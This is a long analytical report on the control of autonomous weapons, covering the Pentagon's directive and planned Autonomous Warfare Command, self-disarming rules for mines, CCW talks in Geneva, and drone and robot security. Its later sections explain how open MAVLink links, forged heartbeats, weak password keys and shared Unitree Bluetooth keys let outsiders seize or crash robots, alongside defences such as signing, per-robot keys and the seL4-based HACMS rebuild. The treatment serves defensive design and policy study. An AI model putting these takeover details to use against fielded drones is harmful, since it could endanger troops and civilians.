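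The office of Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, warned of a revision that shortens testing or weakens human judgment. In a letter to the department, Gallego (2026) asked how it would balance rapid adoption against the risk that an enemy manipulates a weapon into hitting friendly troops or civilians. In response to such worries, a Defense Department official told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator has always been "in the loop". The directive does not require this, because it defines a class of weapons that need no operator after activation and sets out how officials can approve them.

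The Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, says the doctrine describes a future move from systems in which a human starts each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine also says the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. These passages come from a chapter about the future and do not authorise any weapon, and the Pentagon replied that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. If the forecast comes true, more systems will be designed to keep operating when they lose communications.

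CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. If software at headquarters had proposed the truck and the first invented drone's operator had merely accepted it, the drone would still be pursuing a target that a human had selected, and nobody could correct any mistake the software had made after the link failed.

### A command for autonomous weapons

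On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. The command is meant to speed up the adoption of robotic weapons by bringing troops, engineers and companies together. The Pentagon issued follow-up guidance two months later, according to Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. It wants to set up the command by October 2027 and have a plan for choosing its leader by early January, but support in Congress looks doubtful, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

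According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the president can create the command under existing law, but its commander needs Senate confirmation and its planned budget powers may need new legislation. A Senate committee has proposed a similar command.

Faster development would make the rule about changes to approved weapons harder to apply. If engineers update a drone's software every two weeks, someone has to decide 26 times a year whether it differs "substantially" from the version officials approved. A change to the lost-link procedure might look minor in a list of updates but determine whether the drone attacks something after it loses contact.

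The department may not have enough staff for this kind of checking. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the Pentagon's Responsible AI office had three of its 10 posts filled in February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible-AI plan were unfinished. The directive requires weapons that use AI to be consistent with that plan. The office does not approve weapons, so its staff shortage does not show that any particular review was poor.

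### Judgment before launch or a live link

The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and its defenders argue that people can exercise this judgment before launch. A commander who sends a weapon into a stretch of sea that contains only enemy warships has already made the important decision, and watching the weapon fly there would add little. The US government told the United Nations in a 2016 statement, cited by Just Security, that it had deliberately left the phrase flexible because the right level of judgment depends on the surroundings.

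This is a reasonable defence of flexibility, but the facts behind the commander's decision can change after launch, and much faster in a street than on an empty sea. Officials could account for this difference by setting the directive's limits of time and area according to how quickly a place changes, but the text does not require them to.

Human Rights Watch objects that neither version of the directive explains what level of judgment is appropriate or who decides. It wants a ban on weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control, and on autonomous weapons that target people. The directive bans neither type. Outsiders also can't easily check how the reviews work. A Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed one, and in 2023 an official declined to discuss individual weapons.

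The group's strongest objection is to the waiver. In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review. Commanders are most likely to ask for this when heavy jamming has made their ordinary drones useless, which is also when a weapon's behaviour without a link most needs checking. A separate clause still requires a legal review, so a waiver does not free a weapon from the law of war. The U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* requires notice of waivers, but this does not replace the senior review.

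Two of Human Rights Watch's other complaints go too far. It suggests that the new definition of an unintended engagement may leave out harm to bystanders, but the definition still includes unacceptable collateral damage. It also criticises the deletion of a phrase about losing control to unauthorised parties. The 2023 text refers instead to such parties "interfering" with a weapon, which is arguably broader, since a jammer interferes without taking control.

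The same dispute has reached the UN talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons. Fakti.bg, citing The Washington Post, reports that in September 2026 American and Russian diplomats removed from a draft agreement a provision that would have required a person to check certain AI-identified targets before a strike. A check just before a strike would often have needed a live link.

Apart from ethics, there are also military reasons to keep a link. A commander may learn that friendly troops have moved into the search area and need to call off the attack. Gallego asks in a letter whether enemies might exploit accidents with autonomous weapons to turn allied countries against hosting US forces. If so, the military could lose an airbase because of one bad strike.

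A communications link can also save weapons. Suppose a commander sends two drones, one after the other, at each of 10 targets, and each drone has a 60% chance of destroying its target. Without a link, all 20 drones attack those targets. A link lets the commander send the second drone elsewhere whenever the first succeeds, which leaves an average of six drones for other targets without making the original 10 more likely to survive. The saving disappears if the enemy jams the link after the first strike but before the second, so the commander must decide beforehand what the second drone will do in that case.

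## Mines and torpedoes: the duty to become harmless when control ends

The Pentagon's directive excludes mines, although mines attacked without an operator long before robots did. International law has required some mines to disarm themselves since 1907, when a peace conference at The Hague adopted Convention VIII on automatic contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them. These mines must disarm without receiving a message, so jamming cannot stop them from doing so. The convention's rules are probably the closest thing in existing law to a lost-link procedure.

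### One hour at most

Article 1 of the convention, in the text published by the US State Department, bans three kinds of weapon unless they become harmless soon enough. The convention does not specify how they must do this, so the last column of the table gives a plausible mechanism for each.

| Weapon | When it must become harmless | What could trigger the change |
|---|---|---|
| Unanchored contact mine | One hour at most after the person who laid it ceases to control it | A clock |
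| Anchored contact mine | As soon as it breaks loose from its mooring | A switch that the pull of the cable holds closed |
| Torpedo | When it has missed its mark | The end of its run |

The convention does not define "control". A crew that drops floating mines in the path of a pursuer presumably loses control of them when it sails away, if not earlier. In a three-knot current, a mine can then drift 5.6 km before the one-hour limit expires.

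The anchored mine is the closest parallel to a robot on a control link, because its cable is a physical link and breaking the cable disarms the mine. An enemy can exploit this by using minesweepers, which tow gear to cut mooring cables. A mine that complies with the rule is harmless by the time it floats to the surface. A jammer can similarly disarm a robot with an expiring permission. The states at The Hague accepted this military disadvantage to protect peaceful shipping.

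The torpedo rule was easy to apply when torpedoes ran straight. A modern homing torpedo can turn round and try again, so it is unclear when it has missed. A drone that loses sight of a truck and starts searching for it raises the same problem. A limit on total running time would solve it in both cases.

The convention has large gaps. An anchored mine could remain live as long as it stayed on its mooring. States at war only had to do their utmost to make such mines harmless "within a limited time". If they stopped watching the mines, they had to announce the danger zones as soon as military needs allowed. States whose mines did not meet the convention's requirements promised to convert their stocks as soon as possible, with no deadline.

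The convention also applies only if every state in the war has joined it. Bulgaria signed but did not ratify, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention relative to the laying of automatic submarine contact mines*, so its entry into the First World War would have been enough to suspend the rules for everyone. A law article, *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, concludes that the convention has never strictly applied in any war. The convention doesn't cover modern influence mines, which react to a passing ship without touching it. But the article finds that the convention has shaped customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states through their general practice.

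### Three ways to disarm a mine

Land mines have more detailed rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular types of weapon. Its *Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996* (1996) defines three ways a mine can disable itself.

| Mechanism | What happens | What is left on the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Self-destruction | An automatic mechanism destroys the mine | Fragments |
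| Self-neutralisation | A built-in automatic mechanism makes the mine inoperable | An intact mine with its explosive |
| Self-deactivation | An essential component, such as a battery, runs out irreversibly | An intact mine with its explosive |

The strictest rules apply to remotely delivered anti-personnel mines, which aircraft, artillery or rockets scatter over an area. These mines must be designed to self-destruct and, as a back-up, to self-deactivate. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days.

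Suppose an army scatters 10,000 such mines, all of them activate, and they only just meet the standard. After 30 days, 9,000 have destroyed themselves and 1,000 remain. After 120 days, 10 can still explode when someone steps on them. If no others have destroyed themselves, the remaining 990 are intact but inert. The protocol sets no limit between day 30 and day 120, so all 1,000 could stay live for most of that time.

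To get from 1,000 live mines to 10, the back-up must work in 99% of the mines that failed to self-destruct. This is demanding, but a fault that prevents self-destruction can also make the mine harmless. If the battery dies early, the mine cannot destroy itself, but it cannot detonate under a victim's foot either, as long as its fuse needs the battery. With two radios that share a battery, the same fault would disable both the main radio and its back-up.

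These figures are design standards. To show with 95% confidence that no more than one mine in 1,000 stays live, testers would need to test about 3,000 mines without a single failure. States could also postpone compliance for older mines for up to nine years after the protocol took effect. The Dutch Treaty Database records that Belarus made a declaration under that clause in 2004. For remotely delivered anti-vehicle mines, the protocol gives no percentages and requires self-destruction or self-neutralisation only "to the extent feasible".

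### Guards instead of clocks

Anti-personnel mines that soldiers lay by hand don't need these mechanisms if the soldiers fence, mark and monitor the area and clear the mines before they leave. Mines that throw fragments in one direction don't need the fence and markings for up to 72 hours if the unit that laid them stays close by and keeps civilians out.

The protocol thus lets an army either fit its mines with timers or have people guard them. But if enemy action forces the guards out, the army no longer has to maintain the fence or clear the mines until it regains the area. The mines then remain live and unguarded. Whoever captures the ground must protect civilians from them as far as feasible.

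This exemption would be a bad model for robots because it would excuse the owner from supervising a robot when an enemy jams the link, which is when supervision is most likely to fail. The Hague rule for floating mines works better because the mine must become harmless within a set time after control ends, whatever the cause.

### What clearance teams found

Self-destruct mechanisms have performed worse in war than their makers promised. US forces scattered about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War, according to a 2002 General Accounting Office report. The Pentagon expected one in 10,000 to fail, which would have left about 12. A clearance company found nearly 2,000 in one of seven sectors in Kuwait.

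That is at least 1.7% of all the mines used, far above the Pentagon's figure but well below the protocol's 10% limit for self-destruction failures. The percentage does not measure how many of the mines could still have killed someone who stepped on them, because many of their batteries had probably run out. Some may never have armed after landing. The protocol counts only "activated" mines, so a mine that fails to arm does not count against its maker, though a clearance team still has to deal with it.

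The M85, an Israeli-designed bomblet scattered by artillery shells, had a similar record. It has a self-destruct fuse, though it is not a mine. A 2007 study published by the charity Norwegian People's Aid estimated that about 10% of the self-destructing M85s used in Lebanon in 2006 had failed, compared with around 1% in tests. Test ranges may not show how often bomblets fail when they land in soft soil or get caught in trees.

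Critics of self-destructing weapons object that even a low failure rate leaves many live weapons if an army uses enough of them. A million mines that barely met the protocol's standard would leave 1,000 live ones after 120 days, hidden among up to 99,000 inert ones. A farmer cannot tell them apart, so all the mined land stays out of use until someone clears it.

Supporters can reply that without these mechanisms, all million mines could stay live for years. This argument is strong if the army would have used the same number of mines anyway, but weaker if the promise of self-destruction encourages it to scatter more mines or place them closer to villages.

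### A robot is harder to switch off

A mine is stationary and its only function is to explode, so a dead battery removes most of the danger. A robot's battery may also power its rotors, steering and brakes. If a small drone flying at 25 metres a second and a height of 120 metres loses all power, it falls for about five seconds and hits the ground some 120 metres further on. A ground vehicle travelling at 15 metres a second can coast for several hundred metres on a level road if its brakes need power. Spring-loaded brakes that engage when power fails would stop it sooner, but possibly in the middle of a crossroads.

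The mine rules therefore transfer much better to a robot's weapon than to the whole machine. A designer could give the firing circuit its own small battery that nobody can recharge in the field. If the software failed to end permission to fire when it expired, the weapon would still become unable to fire once this battery ran out. Cold and age affect how long a battery lasts, so it can serve only as a back-up to a more exact clock, as it does in a mine. An enemy who captured the robot could also replace the battery.

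Self-destruction is riskier for a robot than for a mine because the robot may be anywhere when it explodes. A mine explodes where it landed, in an area the army should have recorded, but a drone may have drifted over a town. A destruct command sent by radio can also reach the wrong aircraft. A drone that disarms itself and crashes still leaves an explosive charge on the ground, as the 990 inert mines do.

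The time limits don't transfer to robots either. In one hour, a mine in a three-knot current drifts at most 5.6 km. A drone flying at 100 km/h could be anywhere in a circle of about 31,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Belgium. A time limit for a robot has to depend on its speed or be combined with a limit on area.

### Two years to write new rules

On 21 November 2026, CCW member states agreed in Geneva to develop an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons within two years. A group of government experts will draft it and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate".

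The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the decision a "significant achievement", while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Any of the CCW's 128 member states can block a decision, so a binding protocol by 2028 looks unlikely unless those three drop their opposition.

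The experts already have a December 2025 draft to work from, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). It says that states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon can make on its own. They should also ensure that the weapon can be deactivated "in a timely manner and/or" has a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation, the same three mechanisms as in the mine protocol.

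The draft has no rule for lost contact, and the "and/or" in its deactivation clause makes this gap worse. A weapon that stops only on a radio command would meet the clause, even though a jammer could block the command. If the clause said "and" instead, the weapon would also need a mechanism that works without a link.

Delegates argued over this clause on 1 September 2026, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The United States objected to the phrase "in a timely manner" because the law of war sets no general time limit on weapons. It proposed borrowing from the mine protocol and requiring deactivation "to the extent feasible" once a weapon no longer serves its military purpose. China noted that some small weapons already deactivate themselves when disconnected, and wanted such features included "as needed".

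The American delegate also said that neutralising a weapon or intervening in its operation is sometimes not feasible. This is true of sending a stop command under jamming, but it is much less convincing for a timer, which needs no link. Applying the mine rule to robots would also leave open who decides that the weapon's purpose has ended. The people who lay a mine estimate this in advance and set its lifetime to match. The owners of a robot that may lose contact must do the same or leave the decision to its software.

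Finland pointed out that every weapon reaches a point after which a human can no longer abort the attack. Singapore doubted that people could intervene in air defence, where they have only seconds. These are good reasons not to require a live link at every moment, but they don't justify letting a weapon start another attack long after it has lost contact.

The group adopted its final report on 4 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says late changes removed references to the design, predictability and reliability of weapons. Reliability is important for self-deactivation, as the mines in Kuwait showed. The chair's summary, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, mentions control measures in general but not deactivation.

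The group did settle that the definition depends on what a weapon can do, not on its intended purpose. The chair recorded this before the group adopted the report by consensus, according to a separate United Nations transcript. The US directive, by contrast, defines semi-autonomous weapons partly by intention. Under the Geneva definition, a drone that can choose a new target after losing its link would count as autonomous, even if its crew never meant it to choose one.

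The September draft removed the limit on how many attacks a weapon could make before it needed new authorisation. Norway wanted to keep the limit, while Denmark welcomed its removal. Such a limit, like the one on shots for a divided fleet, still applies when the weapon loses contact. The Red Cross noted that the proposed measures set no maximum area or duration. The mine protocol shows that states can agree on numerical limits, at least for a weapon that stays where it lands.

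## MAVLink and Unitree: control channels that accept a stranger's commands

Unlike a mine that disarms itself on a timer, a small drone depends on messages from its operator, and by default many small drones obey anyone who sends commands in the right format. That format is often MAVLink, a public protocol that the ArduPilot and PX4 autopilots use to exchange messages with ground stations. Each MAVLink message includes a number identifying its sender, but anyone can enter any number. The message also has a checksum, which detects radio errors but not forgeries, because a forger can calculate a correct checksum.

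### Open by default

On an unprotected link, an outsider within range can start or stop the motors, replace the mission, change flight settings or crash the aircraft, according to PX4's *MAVLink Security Hardening for Production Deployments*. A false battery report can also trigger an emergency landing. These attacks all use ordinary messages, and the autopilot cannot verify who sent them. PX4's developers left the link open to simplify development and testing, and they expect the companies that build drones with PX4 to secure it.

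CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, nevertheless treated the default as a vulnerability. Its *ICSA-26-090-02* (2026), an advisory of 31 March, lists the defence industry among the sectors concerned. CISA knew of no attacks that had exploited the weakness. NIST's *CVE-2026-1579* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, records CISA's severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The score reflects what an intruder could do on an open link and does not account for how many drones in service have one. In late November 2026, PX4 still accepted every message unless the owner had set a key.

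At least one robot that armed forces use had the same weakness. The Vision 60, a four-legged machine made by Ghost Robotics, used an unauthenticated protocol based on MAVLink, according to *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025), an advisory from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity agency. An outsider could pose as the operator's tablet and take full control. A second INCIBE advisory with the same title (July 2026) describes a different flaw that let anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi steer it and use its emergency stop. An intruder on the local network could also disconnect the operator and keep them from regaining control, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-12991* (2026). INCIBE knew of no fix when it published either advisory.

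### How MAVLink 2 signs a message

The second version of the protocol, MAVLink 2, offers message signing as an option. MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)* specifies how it works:

1. The owner stores the same secret key, 32 bytes long, on the drone and the ground station, preferably over a cable.
2. The sender adds a link number to each message, which identifies the radio or cable that carries it.
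3. The sender adds a timestamp, which counts units of 10 microseconds since the start of 2015 and must increase with every message on that link.
4. The sender joins the key, the message, the link number and the timestamp and runs them through SHA-256, a function that turns any input into 256 bits. Changing any part of the input changes the result unpredictably. The first 48 bits are the signature.
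5. The sender transmits everything except the key. The link number, timestamp and signature add 13 bytes to the message.
6. The receiver repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key and discards the message if the signatures differ.

Suppose an operator orders a drone to climb to 100 metres and an enemy changes the order to 10 metres. The old signature no longer matches the message, and the enemy cannot calculate a new one without the key.

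The timestamp protects against replay. If an enemy records an order at noon and sends it again at 12:10, its signature is still correct, but the drone rejects any message that is older than the last one it accepted from the same sender on the same link, or more than a minute behind its own clock. The enemy can't change the timestamp without invalidating the signature. The drone keeps a separate record for each link because a slow radio may deliver a genuine message after a faster Wi-Fi link has delivered a newer one.

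An enemy could also try to guess the signature, which has 2⁴⁸ possible values, or about 281 trillion. At 1,000 attempts a second, trying them all would take about 8,900 years, and on average the enemy would succeed after half that time. A correct guess would get only one message accepted. If the enemy attacked 100 drones at once, the first success would still take about 88 years on average.

The key can be much easier to guess if it comes from a password, which MAVLink permits. An enemy who has recorded a signed message can test passwords against it without contacting the drone. At a billion guesses a second, trying every password of eight lower-case letters takes three and a half minutes. A randomly generated key avoids this problem.

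### What signing leaves open

Signing does not hide the content of messages, so an eavesdropper can still read commands and positions. Like encryption, it doesn't defeat jamming either.

It also does not catch every late message. If interference delays a genuine command by 40 seconds and nothing newer has arrived, the drone accepts it. That is harmless for a battery-level request but not for an order to fire. The session numbers that would have protected the Predator from its late rudder command would also help here.

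A restart can weaken the protection further. According to PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing*, most people turn a drone off by unplugging the battery, so the stored timestamp usually dates from the day someone set the key. If the drone restarts where jamming blocks satellite time, it could accept old recorded messages until a newer genuine one arrives. MAVLink recommends saving the timestamp at least once a minute, which would leave fewer old recordings that the drone could accept.

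The most serious exception is the heartbeat, which PX4 accepts without a signature because some equipment cannot sign. Anyone can therefore forge heartbeats, even when signing is on. OWASP's *Drone Security Cheat Sheet*, guidance from a software security non-profit, recommends treating a heartbeat as a sign that the sender is active, not as authority to give commands. This is not enough for a military robot, because an enemy who blocked the operator's commands and sent false heartbeats might keep the drone from starting its lost-link procedure. Designers should let only signed messages restart the lost-link timer or renew a permission to fire.

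### Unitree robots that could infect one another

Encryption and authentication do little good if every robot has the same keys. On 20 September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids from the Chinese company Unitree, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). Owners set up the robot's Wi-Fi over Bluetooth. The robots encrypted this connection with built-in keys that were the same on all of them, and Makris had published those keys in July. The software treated anyone who had the keys as an authorised user and did not properly check what that user sent, so an outsider could gain full control.

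A hacked robot could then look for other Unitree robots within Bluetooth range and take them over without human help. If each hacked robot took over another every minute, one would lead to a total of 128 after seven minutes, provided enough robots were in range. The researchers' published demonstration only restarts a robot. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* points out that actual spread would depend on how owners configure, update and use their machines.

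The researchers had contacted Unitree in May, but the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September it said that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon, and stressed that its robots work offline by default, according to Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics addresses robot security flaw, update imminent*. This is a weak defence, since the attack used Bluetooth and needed no internet connection. In April, after researchers found a backdoor in an older model, Unitree said the Go2 and its humanoids were more secure, according to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025). That may have been true of the backdoor, but the same models turned out to have the Bluetooth flaw.

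In August 2026 another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, published a different way to take over the G1 by Bluetooth. A Unitree cloud service contributed to the problem by giving a robot's secret key to any logged-in customer without checking who owned the robot, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026). Unitree had closed this cloud gap in July. Laflamme showed that the attack could spread between robots, but tested this only on two in one room. SC Media's *Two root remote code execution flaws found in Unitree G1 EDU robot* (2026) found no confirmed fix for the robot's own software at the time of the disclosure. Unitree released an update on 1 September that reportedly blocks the attack, though Laflamme had not checked it.

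### One robot captured out of 100

An army that chooses its own secret keys avoids Unitree's mistake, but still has to decide how many robots share each key. PX4 stores its key on a removable memory card, where anyone who holds the drone can read it. The table shows what happens if an enemy captures one robot in a fleet of 100 and extracts its keys.

| Scheme | Other robots the enemy can command | What the owners have to do |
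|---|---|---|
| One key for the whole fleet | 99 | Replace the key on 99 robots and every station |
| Ten groups of ten, with one key each | 9 | Replace the key on 9 robots and the stations that control them |
| One key per robot | None | Delete one key at each station |
| Private key at the station, public key on the robots | None | Tell the fleet to ignore reports from the captured robot |

In the last two cases, the enemy can still send false reports in the captured robot's name until the owners notice. None of the schemes works once the enemy captures a station with all its keys, unless the station keeps them in a chip that signs messages but never releases the keys.

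MAVLink signing works most simply with one shared key, and PX4 uses it that way. Every device that holds the key can sign as any other, so a captured drone's key lets the enemy pose as the operator. Replacing the key by radio would be a poor remedy, for three reasons:

- PX4 requires a message signed with the old key, which the enemy also has. The enemy could change the key first and lock the owners out.
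- The message is not encrypted, so the enemy could read the new key.
- PX4 rejects key changes while the drone is armed, which here means that its motors are enabled. Drones in the air have to land first.

The owners would therefore have to visit the other 99 robots. At five minutes each, this takes more than eight hours.

With one key per robot, the station has to sign an order to a fleet of 100 robots 100 times. If each copy is 50 bytes, a radio that carries 57,600 bits a second takes 0.7 seconds to send them all. That delay is tolerable for a stop order, but it could become a problem on a slower or crowded link. Robots that relay orders also cannot check those meant for their neighbours. Public-key signatures solve both problems because every robot can check the same signed order, but a common type takes up 64 bytes, compared with six for MAVLink's signature.

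Existing software is another obstacle. MAVLink's own C and Python libraries support only one key per link, although the protocol permits more. By default, the C library also keeps timestamp records for only 16 combinations of sender and link and rejects any others, according to MAVLink's *C 消息签名 (mavgen)*, the Chinese edition of its guide. A station for 100 robots would need a higher limit.

Each robot's individual key also needs permissions limited to that robot. Modern Robotics & A.I. reported that Shark's robot vacuum cleaners each had their own digital certificate, but someone with one machine's certificate could send commands to others in the same cloud region. Until SharkNinja, the maker, fixed this in July 2026, the separate certificates gave the machines little more protection from one another than a shared key would have.

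### Separate keys for driving, updates and shutdown

In PX4, the same key authenticates commands to steer the vehicle, crash it deliberately, access its files and change the key itself. A safer design would divide these commands among at least three keys.

The driving key has to be at the control station, where it is most exposed. The key that signs software updates can stay in a guarded workshop, because robots need only its public half to check an update. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an attacker could obtain the key material that protects Unitree's updates and alter the updates, and the robots would trust the result. The flaw appeared to affect all of Unitree's current products in February 2026, although nobody had published a way to install an altered update without the owner's knowledge.

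A separate shutdown key lets a supervisor stop a robot after an intruder has taken over the driving station. The key works best with its own receiver, like the secure destruct receivers on some aircraft. Without a separate receiver, the onboard computer needs internal barriers that keep an intruder in the driving software from interfering with the shutdown software.

The owners also have to decide how many people should hold a copy of the shutdown key. Suppose each holder is out of reach 10% of the time, and each copy has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year. With one holder, the robots can't be stopped during that 10% of the time. With three, this falls to 0.1% if the absences are independent, but the chance that an enemy steals at least one copy in a year rises to about 3%. Three copies look like the better choice if a thief's stop command would only disarm the weapons for a while, but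 not if it would make aircraft crash.

### Erasing and replacing keys

A robot can protect its keys by erasing them when someone captures it. A designer might keep them in memory that needs constant power and fit a switch that cuts the power when someone opens the case. But a brief power failure in flight would also erase the keys, and the drone would then reject its operators' commands. Capture is also hard to detect in software, since a drone lying in a field may be among enemy or friendly troops.

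Keys that expire are more dependable. If the owners load a new key every morning and it expires at midnight, an enemy who captures a drone at noon can use the key for at most 12 hours. The robots need accurate clocks for this, as they do for expiring permissions.

Replacing a key is hardest when the network is down. The station can encrypt the new fleet key separately for each of the remaining 99 robots, using a second key that only that robot and the station hold. Any robot can pass these packets on, since only the intended recipient can decrypt each one. At 100 bytes per packet, all 99 take 1.4 seconds to send over the same radio. Storing spare fleet keys on every robot does not help, because the captured robot has the spares too.

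Robots out of contact will keep the old key and reject orders signed with the new one, so the station should send stop orders signed with each key for a while. The enemy can also use the old key on these robots, either to stop them or to renew their permission to fire. It would be sensible for robots to accept an expired key only for orders that stop an attack. The enemy could then disarm some of the fleet but not keep it firing.

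### What protection costs a cheap drone

Signing adds little delay. The extra 13 bytes per message take less than 2 milliseconds to send on a radio that carries 57,600 bits a second. At 50 messages a second, those bytes use 9% of the radio's capacity, which matters more on a crowded link.

Labour may be a bigger burden than transmission. If a factory makes 10,000 attack drones a month and needs two minutes to load and record a key for each, the work takes 333 hours a month, enough to occupy about two full-time employees. This adds very little to the price of drones that cost $1,000 each. But the army must also get the right keys to the right crews, and a mix-up could leave a unit with drones it cannot fly.

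Lost keys are a bigger risk. PX4 deliberately has no software method for recovering from a lost key, because an attacker could use it too. Someone has to remove the memory card or reprogram the drone through a debugging port, which is impossible in flight. Leaving the key unset can also lock the owner out, because PX4 accepts the first key from anyone who can reach the link. The owner should set a key before the drone first goes near an untrusted network.

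The main alternative to message signing is an encrypted radio. In the forum thread *Message Signing In PX4*, John asked about adding signing and noted that a proposal had been waiting since 2021. A developer replied that there were probably better ways than adding more to MAVLink messages. In PX4's current guide, signing is optional if the radio or network already provides authenticated encryption, which also hides the content. According to the guide, nobody has audited PX4's implementation of signing. Encryption is the better choice for a military drone if the radio supports it, but its keys need the same care as signing keys.

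Leaving the link open is reasonable for a test drone over an empty field, but not for a drone carrying weapons. Losing the key is much like having the link jammed, which designers already have to plan for with lost-link procedures and expiring permissions. Those measures do not protect against a stranger who can send valid commands and renewals. In PX4, losing the key differs from jamming because the drone still accepts unsigned heartbeats from a station without the right key. The drone may then ignore all of the station's commands but not start its lost-link procedure until the operator switches off the station's transmitter.

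## The Unmanned Little Bird: confining an intruder to one part of the software

Authentication keeps strangers from sending commands by radio, but an intruder can also get in through a camera, a USB stick or a software supplier and send commands from inside the machine. DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) tried to limit how far such an intruder could get. Engineers rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter about 10 metres long that can fly with or without a pilot. Professional hackers attacked both aircraft before and after the rebuild.

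### Six weeks with the source code

The programme relied on formal methods, mathematical techniques for proving that a program meets its specification. Ordinary tests cover only some of the possible inputs, while a proof covers all of them if its assumptions hold.

*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes the tests, in which DARPA gave the hackers six weeks with the original aircraft, their documentation and source code. The hackers connected to the quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the drone themselves. Fisher and colleagues suspect that the manufacturer cared more about ensuring that someone could always control the drone than about keeping strangers out.

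Hackers compromised the helicopter within an hour by exploiting configuration and memory faults involving third-party components, according to *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018). Boeing's engineers had been confident it was immune to such attacks, according to DARPA's *HACMS*. The hackers could have crashed it or sent it anywhere they liked.

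The testers then got another six weeks after each stage of the rebuilding.

| Stage | What the testers had | What they achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Original aircraft | Documents and source code | They took control of both |
| Quadcopter after the first stage | The same | They found no way in by radio |
| Both aircraft after the second stage | The same, plus administrator rights over the part that ran the camera software | They could destroy the camera software but not get out of its part |

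In their final report, the testers called the aircraft resilient against "most forms of attack" and found no breach of the isolation between the formally verified components. This is strong evidence, because the testers started with the source code and a foothold on board, which few real attackers have. But DARPA had excluded physical access and hardware attacks from the test, and an enemy who captures a drone can study it for longer than the testers' six weeks.

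### Memory walls and permission to talk

The helicopter has a flight computer, which keeps it stable and moves the controls, and a mission computer, which communicates with the ground station and manages the camera. The original mission software was a single application of about 87,000 lines running on Linux, so an intruder who broke into one part could reach the rest. Boeing divided it into separate parts for flight commands, the camera and data recording, and added parts to check who sent each command. It ran all these parts on seL4, a microkernel, which is a small operating system core that runs with full control of the processor.

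seL4 separates programs in two ways. The first is memory isolation. Whenever a program reads or writes memory, the processor looks up the address in a table that only the kernel can change. If the camera program's table has no entry for the memory that holds the secret keys, the program has no address it could use to read them.

Programs also need explicit rights, called capabilities, to communicate. The kernel keeps a list of what each program may do, such as send messages to one mailbox. A program without that right cannot send the message, and it cannot forge the right because the list is in the kernel's memory. If a drone's camera program may write only to a video mailbox, it cannot send messages to the motors.

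The proof shows that the kernel's C code behaves exactly as its specification describes and, on some processors, that the machine code matches the C code. Further proofs show that no program can read or change another's data, or gain new rights, beyond what the initial settings allow. According to the seL4 project, nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since its developers completed the first proof in 2009.

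Fisher and colleagues report that the kernel has about 10,000 lines of code, and that its proof has about 480,000 lines and took 11 person-years. At the same rate per line of code, proving the helicopter's 87,000 lines of mission software would take about 96 person-years. HACMS therefore concentrated on the kernel and a few critical components, and left the camera software largely as it was.

### The camera program tries to reach the controls

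A demonstration with the quadcopter in April 2017 followed an intruder step by step. Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017) describes the attack on an unprotected version of the software and then on the rebuilt one:

1. The attackers broke into the camera program through the drone's open Wi-Fi link.
2. They searched the computer's memory for the keys that protected the control link. In the unprotected version, they found the keys and replaced them with their own, so the real operator lost contact. They then landed the drone in "hostile territory". In the rebuilt version, they saw only blank memory.
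3. They started a program that endlessly copied itself, to use up the computer's processing power. It crashed the camera's part of the software, but the control link and the flight software kept working.
4. The operator restarted the camera's part by radio, which took a few seconds, and landed the drone safely.

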